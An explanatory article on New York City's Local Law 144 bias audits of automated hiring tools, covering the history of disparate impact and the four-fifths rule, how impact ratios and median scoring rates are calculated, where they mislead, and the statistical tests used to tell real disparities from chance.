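# What Mandated Bias Audits of AI Systems Measure and Miss

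## What a mandated bias audit is

A bias audit checks whether a procedure for choosing among people gives different results for different groups, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. Employers in the United States have run such checks on written tests for decades, but laws requiring them for software are new. New York City enacted the best-studied example, Local Law 144, in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An employer may not use one in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the findings.

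Other governments regulate such software differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and that Canada's federal institutions must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a long questionnaire about risks and remedies. New York City's law requires each employer to post its figures publicly online, so most of the evidence on how mandated bias audits work in practice comes from that city.

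### The basic arithmetic

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool moves 50 of the men and 40 of the women forward to an interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, here 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, for women and 1.0 for men, who have the highest rate.

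A ratio of 0.8 means that female applicants were four-fifths as likely as male applicants to pass. If the tool had passed women at the same rate as men, ten more women would have reached the interview.

Some tools give each candidate a score and let the employer set the cutoff. The New York law replaces the selection rate for these tools with a scoring rate, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. Auditors then divide scoring rates the same way they divide selection rates.

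Personnel specialists use the term "adverse impact" for a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause. The shortfall of ten women could be due to a badly built tool, a real difference in experience between the men and women who happened to apply, or chance.

### Disparate impact in American law

The legal theory based on adverse impact is much older than AI hiring software and arose from a dispute over written tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but let employers keep using any "professionally developed ability test" that they did not design, intend or use to discriminate. Some employers took this to permit any test written by a professional, whatever its effect on minority applicants, as long as they meant no harm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, began issuing guidelines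 in 1966. The government held that intent was irrelevant and that any test screening out a higher proportion of minority applicants was unlawful unless the employer could show that it fairly measured or predicted job performance. The Supreme Court adopted the same principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress confirmed it in 1972. EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) recounts this history in its opening pages.

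Lawyers call the theory disparate impact. Under it, a neutral practice with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. (Deliberate discrimination is a separate wrong, disparate treatment.) A disparate-impact case has three steps, which the computer scientist Manish Raghavan and the law professor Pauline Kim lay out in their article on the subject, Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*:

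1. The people bringing the case must produce evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
2. The employer may then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the other side can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

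In the example above, the rejected women would first cite the two selection rates, 50% and 40%. The employer would respond with validation, meaning evidence that the tool measures or predicts what the job requires. That evidence might be a statistical relation between candidates' scores and their later performance, or a demonstration that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. The women could reply that a different test predicts performance equally well and passes more women. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, the comparison of selection rates. It does not measure whether the tool picks good workers or whether a fairer tool was available.

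The federal government has recently turned against the theory of disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still face liability because the opinion lacks the force of law.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

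Defining adverse impact as a "substantially" lower rate requires deciding what counts as substantial. By the end of 1976, federal agencies were using two conflicting sets of guidelines on employee selection. The Carter administration pushed them to agree, and in August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (the 1978 Guidelines).

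That text contains the four-fifths rule. In the version in the federal code in 2010, EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above. This threshold corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8.

The agencies used the rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) states that it was "not intended as a legal definition". In the document's worked example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The agencies flagged only the American Indian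 figure, because the rule applies only to ratios below four-fifths. So the women in the earlier example, at 40 out of 100, would not have drawn the agencies' attention on that figure alone. At 39 out of 100, they would have, because the ratio falls to 0.78.

The Guidelines allow several exceptions to the threshold, which it needs because a single applicant can change the result. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies also recognized that the ratio depends on who applies. An employer that recruits widely among women may draw an unusually large and varied pool of female applicants, which may lower its ratio. An employer with a reputation for turning Black applicants away may receive only a few applications from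 them, and its past discrimination can then make the ratio look acceptable. The EEOC gave both examples in 1978 as reasons not to apply the rule automatically.

If a low ratio indicated that a hiring procedure had adverse impact, the Guidelines required the employer to change, drop or justify it, and justifying it normally meant validating it. Employers whose procedures had no adverse impact did not have to validate them. Validation was technical and expensive, so, as Raghavan and Kim point out, employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios at or above 0.8, and that threshold attracted far more attention than a rule of thumb deserves. The courts never adopted it as the test. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that judges too had used it only as a rule of thumb, and federal appeals courts have ruled both for and against employers on each side of 0.8. Raghavan and Kim conclude from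 the case law that a ratio under 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to win.

### What Local Law 144 orders

New York's council left the details of its law to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The Department published a first draft of its rule in September 2022 and a second that December, held a hearing on each, and adopted the final text in 2023. The best guides to what an employer has to do are the final text (DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023) and the Department's frequently asked questions (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

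Employers and employment agencies bear the duties. The vendor that built the tool has none, although it may commission an audit for its customers to rely on. The duties apply when the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, when a fully remote job belongs to an office there, or when the employment agency itself is in the city. The law covers screening as well as the final choice, so a program that only decides which résumés a recruiter reads can be an AEDT. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply. A tool is an AEDT only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, weighs more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions that people reached by other means.

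An employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year, so continued use requires a new audit annually. To count as independent, the auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, must not work for the employer or the vendor, and must have no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The auditor normally uses historical data from real applicants whom the tool assessed, and may use other data only where the historical data is insufficient.

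At a minimum, the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The categories come from the EEO-1 form, which larger employers already use to report on their workforce to the federal government. The rule's sample tables have seven racial and ethnic groups, and so fourteen combinations. The auditor must also state how many people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown, and may exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

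The combined categories go beyond the federal model. In 1979 the agencies saw no need to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because they reasoned that a procedure fair to each sex and each race was unlikely to harm a subgroup. The EEOC did add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. But a procedure can have equal selection rates by sex and by race and still disadvantage a subgroup. Suppose 50 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool advances 30 white men, 20 Black men, 20 white women and 30 Black women. Men and women each advance at 50%, as do white and Black applicants, so every ratio by sex or by race is 1.0. Only the combined table shows that Black men and white women advance at 40% and the other two groups at 60%, a ratio of 0.67.

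The city's law also differs from the 1978 Guidelines in scope. The Guidelines start from the whole selection process for a job, and if the overall result shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually leave its parts alone. A New York audit covers a single tool, which may be one of several stages, and does not cover what the employer does with the candidates afterwards.

**Publication.** Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, or a clearly labelled link to one. The summary has to give:

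- the date of the audit and the source of the data, with an explanation of them;
- the number of applicants in each category, with their selection or scoring rates and impact ratios;
- the number of people in unknown categories.

Next to it, the employer must give the date it began using the tool. The employer must keep all of this posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The law does not require anyone to publish the auditor's full report.

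**Notice.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough, and it need not name a particular job. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process or an accommodation under other laws, but the rule does not require the employer to offer a different process. New York City's slides for auditors, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023), also list a duty to disclose what kind of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

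**Penalties.** Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires yearly independent audits. Under that law, according to Cen and Alur, a large online platform that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### No pass mark

A tool does not have to reach a minimum score at any point in this sequence. The Department took the impact ratio from the 1978 Guidelines, and its rule cites the section that contains the four-fifths rule, but it did not adopt the 0.8 threshold or any other. In its list of questions, the Department addresses whether an employer must stop using a tool when the audit seems to indicate a disparate impact, and answers that the law "does not require any specific actions" on the basis of the results.

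The rule includes an invented example in which an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit" and an auditor tabulates the results. Twelve of 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, compared with three of 12 Asian women (25%), which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The ratio for white men is 0.47. DCWP presents the tables to show how to do the calculations and does not comment on the figures. Under the 1978 Guidelines, ratios this low would ordinarily have led to questions about validation, although the agencies might first have asked for more data because the groups are so small. Under Local Law 144, the employer can keep using the tool as long as it posts the tables and gives notice.

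A bad audit result can still matter under other laws. Federal, state and city bans on discrimination apply to automated tools as they do to any other hiring method, and a rejected candidate might use a published ratio as initial evidence in a disparate-impact case. The Department refers such claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights and checks only whether the audit took place and the notices went out. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 on time therefore complies with Local Law 144, and one that never commissioned an audit violates it even if its tool treats every group alike.

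## How the impact ratio is calculated

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to and what the tool did with the application. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have done the job well, which employers never find out about the people they reject. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), the founder and the lead data scientist of the audit firm Eticas, write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the ratio alone is a misleading guide to fairness. They still understand why New York City chose it, because it can be calculated for a live system where no one knows which decisions were correct.

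### Tools that select

For a tool that moves some applicants forward and stops the rest, DCWP has the auditor compare selection rates:

> impact ratio of a group = its selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The Department's rule illustrates this formula with an invented résumé screener. The screener advances 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the women's ratio is 0.98. When the auditor groups the same applicants by both sex and race, white men have the highest rate, 215 of 412, or 52.2%. Black men advance at 42.0%, a ratio of 0.81. Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.79, but there are only 17 of them, and if one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90.

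The benchmark is the group with the highest rate in each table, so it changes from one table to the next. In the Department's "culture fit" example, women have a ratio of 0.82 when the auditor compares them with men as a whole. In the combined table, the benchmark is the 75% rate of Hispanic men, and most groups of women have ratios of 0.67 or less. Because the divisor is always the highest rate, no correctly calculated ratio can exceed 1, but some employers have published ratios above 1.

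It is easy to make mistakes even in a calculation this simple. The Department's own figures for Hispanic applicants are inconsistent. Its table by race shows 204 of 408 advancing, for a ratio of 0.97. Its combined table shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women advancing, or 172 of 395 in total, which would give a ratio of 0.84.

Some tools sort people into types, such as leadership styles, instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the auditor calculates a separate set of ratios for each type. Suppose a tool labels 60% of men and 40% of women "decisive" and everyone else "supportive". The impact ratio is then 0.67 for women on "decisive" and 0.67 for men on "supportive". Which group is worse off depends on which label the employer prefers, and that can't be determined from the ratios alone.

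A selection rate can also reflect human decisions. In the rule's example, 40 of 100 Hispanic women are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT", and a recruiter may have made some of those selections. Parity, a company that audits models, warned DCWP in 2022 that a hiring manager intent on diversity can offset the effect of a highly discriminatory algorithm on these figures, and that a biased manager can make a fair algorithm look bad.

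### How selectivity changes the ratio

The same ratio can correspond to very different gaps in hiring rates, depending on the share of applicants hired. Raghavan and Kim compare two hiring processes. The first hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and fails the four-fifths rule. The second hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.81, and passes. The gap in the first process is half a percentage point, or five fewer Black hires than white hires if 1,000 people of each race apply. The gap in the second is 17 points, or 170 fewer Black hires.

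Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates reverses which process looks more unequal. The less selective process rejects 10% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. The highly selective process rejects 98% of white applicants and 98.5% of Black applicants, which is almost no difference. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University who develops selection tests, pointed out this asymmetry to DCWP on the day it published its first draft.

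Under the four-fifths rule, the largest permitted gap is a fifth of the top rate. That is 0.4 percentage points when the top rate is 2%, and 18 percentage points when it is 90%. A tool that advances at least 80% of every group always passes.

Raghavan and Kim say only that the selective process is not obviously the more serious threat to equal opportunity, given how few Black applicants it affects. There is a case for using the impact ratio when jobs are scarce. With selection rates of 2% and 1.5%, a Black applicant's chance of getting a job is a quarter lower, which is a real loss to anyone applying for many such jobs. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of rejection rates is more informative. Readers of a New York audit can calculate both ratios from the published selection rates.

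Whether a process passes also depends on the threshold. Jiahao Chen, who runs an algorithmic auditing consultancy, told DCWP that the 80% threshold came out of a 1971 meeting of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Both of Raghavan and Kim's processes would have passed at 70% and failed at 90%.

### From average scores to the median

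When a tool only produces a score, auditors cannot calculate a selection rate until someone picks a cut-off. The city therefore tried two formulas that did not depend on a cut-off.

The first draft of the rule, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), compared average scores:

> impact ratio of a group = average score of the group ÷ average score of the highest-scoring group

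In the draft's example, white men average 86 on "culture fit" and Hispanic women average 47, so the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 47/86, or 0.55. This ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every score would not change the applicants' ranking, but it would raise the ratio to 147/186, or 0.79.

A ratio of averages can also stay close to 1 when one group is much more likely than the other to score high. Suppose two equal-sized groups have an overall average of 50, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. If the groups average 51 and 49, the ratio is 0.96. The ratio falls to 0.8 only when the averages are about 11 points apart, at which point 71% of one group and 29% of the other score above 50.

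The draft drew almost 180 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra's *Updated Rules Issued for New York City’s Local Law 144*. One came from Holistic AI, a London company, which told DCWP that an average is uninformative when a few scores are extreme or when scores cluster around two values. In December 2022, DCWP replaced the average with the median. It listed this among the changes prompted by the comments but gave no reason for it.

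The final rule keeps the median, so the formula now compares scoring rates, the shares of each group above the middle score of the whole sample:

> impact ratio of a group = its scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

Using the median is better than using the average because only the order of the applicants matters, so shifting the scale or adding an extreme score at the top has no effect. In practice, the auditor treats the employer as if it advanced the top half of the pool.

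Tied scores cause a problem because the rule counts only applicants *above* the median. Suppose a tool awards one to five stars to 100 men and 100 women. Thirty men and 20 women get four or five stars, 40 men and 50 women get three, and the other 30 in each group get one or two. The median is three stars. Counting applicants above it gives rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, so the ratio for women is 0.67. Counting those at or above it would give 70% for both groups and a ratio of 1.0.

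In *Proposed Rules to implement Local Law 144, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Oswald (2022) called the scoring rate "unorthodox and (at best) indirect". He objected, among other things, that it ignores the groups' proportions in the pool, which affect the median. If two groups' scores follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the lower-scoring group has an impact ratio of 0.34 when it makes up a tenth of the applicants and 0.57 when it makes up nine-tenths, even though the tool treats everyone identically in both cases.

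### Where the employer draws the line

The larger problem with the median is that few employers advance half of their applicants. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, or about 29 per position. A first screen may pass more people than the employer eventually hires, but with so many applicants per position, the employer's actual cut-off is likely to be well above the median.

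The table gives the share of each of two hypothetical groups that advances at different cut-offs. The groups are equal in size, and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Their averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough that the two curves would nearly coincide on a graph. The ratios are calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Share of all applicants who advance | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
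|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.62 |

An auditor following the New York rule would report an impact ratio of 0.85, which is above four-fifths (0.8). But the ratio would be below 0.8 for an employer that advances fewer than about a third of its applicants, and 0.62 for one that advances 2%. The audit understates the disparity for these employers and exaggerates it for an employer that rejects only the bottom tenth.

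The ratio falls because a small shift in a bell curve changes the relative sizes of the groups most at the edges. At the score halfway between the two averages, the groups are equally common. One standard deviation above that score, there are 82 members of the lower-scoring group for every 100 of the other. The number drops to 67 at two standard deviations and 55 at three. A stricter employer therefore draws a larger share of its candidates from the scores where the lower-scoring group is scarcest.

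In October 2022, the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out to DCWP that a tool may show clear disparate impact at one cut-off and none at another. It wanted the audited cut-off to match the one in use as closely as possible, and employers to publish and explain any difference. The final rule does not require either.

### Measuring every cut-off

*Local Law 144*, by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI (2023), examines both of the city's formulas. It calculates the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from advancing everyone to advancing no one, and plots the results as a curve. The city's median ratio is the middle point of that curve. If two groups have identical score distributions, the curve is a flat line at 1.

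They then constructed pairs of groups for which both of the city's formulas give a ratio at or near 1 even though the groups' prospects differ. In one pair, both groups have an average score of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in one and 14 in the other. A cut-off of 60 passes 5% of the narrower group and 24% of the wider one, a ratio of 0.20. A cut-off of 40 favours the narrower group, by 95% to 76%. This pattern could arise if a tool has less information about one group and gives most of its members middling scores.

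In another pair of groups, the lower half of each scores around 30, but the upper half clusters around 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. The median falls between the low and high clusters, so about half of each group scores above it. If the upper clusters have a standard deviation of 4, a cut-off of 75 admits about 5% of the first group and 45% of the second. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* shows that Holistic AI warned in January 2023, before the Department adopted the median rule, that the rule could give misleading results for distributions with two peaks.

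To test whether the formulas fail on real data as well as on invented distributions, Filippi and colleagues obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to rate candidates from 0 to 100 and advanced those who scored above 50. For each model, the researchers compared the median ratio with the ratio at the company's cut-off, by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. They expected little difference, because 50 is the middle of the scale and should be near the median if scores are symmetrical.

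In four of the 20 comparisons, one ratio was below 0.8 for some group and the other was not. All four concerned ethnicity.

| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

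The median rule missed a disparity in three cases and raised a false alarm in one. The case of Black candidates under model 1 is weak evidence because the two ratios differ by little more than 0.01 and happen to fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The two cases involving candidates of two or more races are more serious, with differences of about 0.10. The ratio of averages flagged none of the four. All ten models came from one company, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. It was also an easy test for the median rule, because the company's cut-off was near the middle and the bell-curve example suggests that the rule does worse as employers become more selective.

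Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements, each of which summarizes the whole curve in one number:

- The area under the curve (AucDI) is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs.
- The probability of a fair ratio (PfDI) is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the researchers tentatively treated anything under 0.8 as a warning. For Black candidates under model 3, the average ratio was 0.74, and only 33% of cut-offs gave a ratio of 0.8 or more. An auditor can also weight the cut-offs by how likely the employer is to use them. The researchers weighted them all equally for simplicity, but acknowledged that better weights could drastically improve the measures.

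Weighting all cut-offs equally is a serious weakness, because half of the weight goes to cut-offs that advance more than half of the applicants, where ratios tend to be high. In the bell-curve example the average ratio is about 0.84, so the AucDI would pass a tool whose ratio is 0.62 for an employer that advances 2%. Averaging only over cut-offs that advance a fifth of applicants or fewer gives about 0.69. The same problem occurs in the company's data. For candidates of two or more races, the AucDI was 0.83 under model 3 and 0.84 under model 5, above the warning line, although the group's ratio was below 0.8 under both models at the cut-off the company used.

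The PfDI did flag both of those groups, at 0.65 and 0.66. It also flagged Asian candidates under model 2, at 0.50, although their ratio at the company's cut-off was 0.91. Such a warning is useful to an employer that has not yet chosen a cut-off, but it was wrong for the cut-off this company used.

If the employer has fixed a cut-off, the researchers recommend calculating the ordinary selection ratio there, and they do not claim that either number can replace it. Otherwise, they prefer several measures to one. Raghavan and Kim similarly advise firms to report a model's accuracy at the thresholds they intend to use. The city could have required the impact ratio at the employer's own cut-off, along with the ratios at a few others in case the employer changes it. An employer could still choose its cut-off to produce a good ratio, but the published figure would at least describe the employer's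 actual decisions.

### Rankings

Some employers use no cut-off. The tool ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads from the top of the list. New York's rule covers tools that rank, but it gives formulas only for selecting, classifying and scoring. An auditor can treat each applicant's position as a score, and the scoring rate is then the share of a group's members who rank in the top half of the list.

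That figure does not depend on the order within each half. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the men rank 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 while the women rank 6 to 15. Five of each are in the top half, so the ratio is 1.0, but a recruiter who reads just the first five applications will see only men.

Raghavan and Kim describe employers who interview down a ranking until they make an offer. The cut-off is then wherever the search ends, which differs between vacancies. Filippi and colleagues note that measures that give less weight to each lower place on the list suit this situation better. For the 20 applicants above, suppose the recruiter has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each application. The recruiter would then have a 35% chance of reading the average man's application and a 15% chance of reading the average woman's, a ratio of 0.42.

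When a recruiter weighs the score alongside other factors, a candidate's rank does not determine whether they advance. Raghavan and Kim add that some newer tools produce no score. These tools may instead extract skills from a résumé or write a description of the candidate, and comparing selection rates cannot detect bias in the wording of that output.

### When later stages reuse the score

Employers can also use the same score at several stages of hiring. Suppose an employer using the tool from the bell-curve example phones the top half of applicants, interviews the top fifth of those it phoned, and makes offers to the top fifth of those it interviewed. The lower-scoring group's ratio is 0.85 at the phone stage, 0.83 at the interview stage and 0.87 at the offer stage. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule on its own, but the ratios multiply, so the lower-scoring group receives offers at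 0.62 times the other group's rate.

If the later stages ignored the score and treated the groups equally, the ratio would stay at 0.85. The audit figure is the same in both situations. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino found in their own audits that human decisions after the model's output often had a large effect on the result. A model's figures may show who ranked highly but not who received an offer. Federal agencies applying the 1978 Guidelines to the whole process would see the 0.62, while a New York employer has to publish only the 0.85.

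## Telling a disparity from chance

An impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could explain it. Raghavan and Kim illustrate this with two firms. The larger hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the smaller hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group.

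An audit usually covers everyone the tool assessed, so the gap is a fact about those applicants. It is a less certain measure of the tool, because the same tool would have produced somewhat different rates with a different set of applicants. An employer deciding whether to keep the tool needs to know how much of the gap is likely to recur.

### Testing one gap

The usual method for large samples is the two-proportion z-test. The analyst supposes that both groups have the same underlying selection rate, estimates that rate by pooling them, and works out how far apart chance alone would typically put the two observed rates:

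> z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. At the larger firm, p is 50/200, or 0.25, and the square root is 0.061. The gap of 0.10 is 1.6 times that, so z is 1.6. If the firm's process treated men and women identically, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 10% of the time, so the p-value is about 10%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96, so the larger firm's gap is not statistically significant.

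The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when a firm selects only a few people. Fisher's exact test instead counts the possible ways to make the selections. The smaller firm hired five of its 20 applicants, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20. In 70% of them, the hires split 3–2 between the sexes. Five people can't be split more evenly than that, so the p-value is 1. Yet every possible split fails the four-fifths rule. Only a 5–0 split, which chance produces 3% of the time, would be significant.

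A confidence interval shows the same uncertainty on the scale of the ratio itself. It gives the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. A common formula for a 95% interval, with x₁ and x₂ as the numbers selected, multiplies and divides the ratio by:

> e^( 1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂ ] )

| Selected in each group | Impact ratio | z | p-value | 95% interval |
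|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.0 (Fisher) | 0.14 to 3.2 |
| 30 of 100 and 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| 300 of 1,000 and 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 | under 0.000001 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 and 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.000008 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

If an interval extends above 1, the group with the lower rate in this sample could have the higher rate in the long run. The interval in the top row is rough because the formula is unreliable for so few hires, but the data clearly rule out almost nothing.

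### False alarms and missed disparities

Suppose a tool advances 30% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run. With 100 applicants per group, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance about 30% of the time. With 1,000 per group, that will happen about 0.1% of the time.

The four-fifths rule can flag a disparity that arose by chance. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated two-stage hiring from pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants, with no underlying difference between majority and minority groups. When 12% of a pool of 200 came from the minority and employers selected 10% or 30% of applicants, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time. Chance can cause false alarms even in a single stage. Such a pool has 24 minority applicants, so a selection rate of 10% yields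 2.4 minority hires on average. The employer will hire one or none 29% of the time by chance, and either result fails the rule if the majority's rate is 10%.

According to Roth and colleagues, the committee that first suggested the rule left out a significance test because many of the people enforcing it might not understand one. Roth and colleagues found that adding a test removed many of the false alarms in their simulations. In the example with 100 applicants per group, requiring both a ratio under 0.8 and a significant difference cuts the false-alarm rate from about 30% to about 5%.

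But significance tests also remove correct flags. When Roth and colleagues simulated groups with realistic differences in test scores, the four-fifths rule flagged about 75% of the hiring processes that combined a cognitive ability test with a structured interview. Significance tests again reduced the number of flags, even though these groups did differ.

Collins and Morris compared several tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (2008) and found that low power limited the tests' value in small samples. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap. If a tool's long-run rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, an audit of 100 men and 100 women has only a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. A result of "no significant difference" in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats the groups alike.

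The sample size an auditor needs depends heavily on how selective the employer is. The table shows how many applicants each group must have for the z-test to detect a true ratio of 0.8 four times out of five.

| Higher group's selection rate | Lower group's selection rate | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 390 |
| 30% | 24% | 860 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |

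An advantage of New York's median formula is that it counts about half of all applicants as successful, so an auditor can measure the ratio at that cut-off with a fairly small sample. But few employers use that cut-off. The ratio at a strict employer's real cut-off is more relevant and much harder to estimate.

### Weighing size against significance

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the tool advances 50% of one group and 49% of the other. The ratio of those rates is 0.98, yet chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits. Raghavan and Kim warn that large data sets let a test pick up small, idiosyncratic differences that may not justify legal action.

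Courts look at both the size of a disparity and its statistical significance. The Supreme Court wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that a disparate-impact case essentially begins with a showing of "a significant statistical disparity". Judges have relied on Fisher's test and similar methods, with significance cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some also require the gap to be large enough to matter in practice. Raghavan and Kim find no fixed formula in the cases. Courts have declined to rely on ratios below 0.8 when the samples were small, as a federal appeals court did in *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000).

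A court needs some way to combine the two measures to decide whether the employer must defend its practice, but an auditor can publish both.

### Fourteen groups and a moving benchmark

The combined table in a New York audit can have 14 groups, and readers naturally look at the lowest ratio. The more groups there are, the lower that ratio tends to be by chance.

Suppose each of the 14 groups has 100 applicants and the tool's true rate is 30% for all of them. In a typical audit, the lowest observed rate will be about 22% and the highest about 38%. New York's formula divides by the highest observed rate, which chance has pushed up, so the lowest ratio will be about 0.59, compared with 0.74 if the formula divided by the true rate. Even with 1,000 applicants per group, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.85, and it would fall below 0.8 roughly one time in 15.

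The Department's "culture fit" example shows how comparing the lowest and highest rates can mislead. Its lowest ratio is 0.33, for three of 12 Asian women against 12 of 16 Hispanic men. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02 for that pair, which would be fairly strong evidence if someone had chosen the pair in advance. But these two groups stand out only because they are the extremes among 14 groups. A chi-squared test, which measures how far all the rates together depart from a common rate, gives a p-value of about 0.5, so a tool that scored every group alike would produce a table at least this uneven about half the time.

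A very small group can also distort every other group's ratio by becoming the benchmark. In the same example, three of four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth man had also scored above it, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.75.

Analysts can correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each one. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 13 groups compared against a benchmark, each p-value has to be below about 0.4% to count as statistically significant. This keeps false alarms rare but misses more real gaps.

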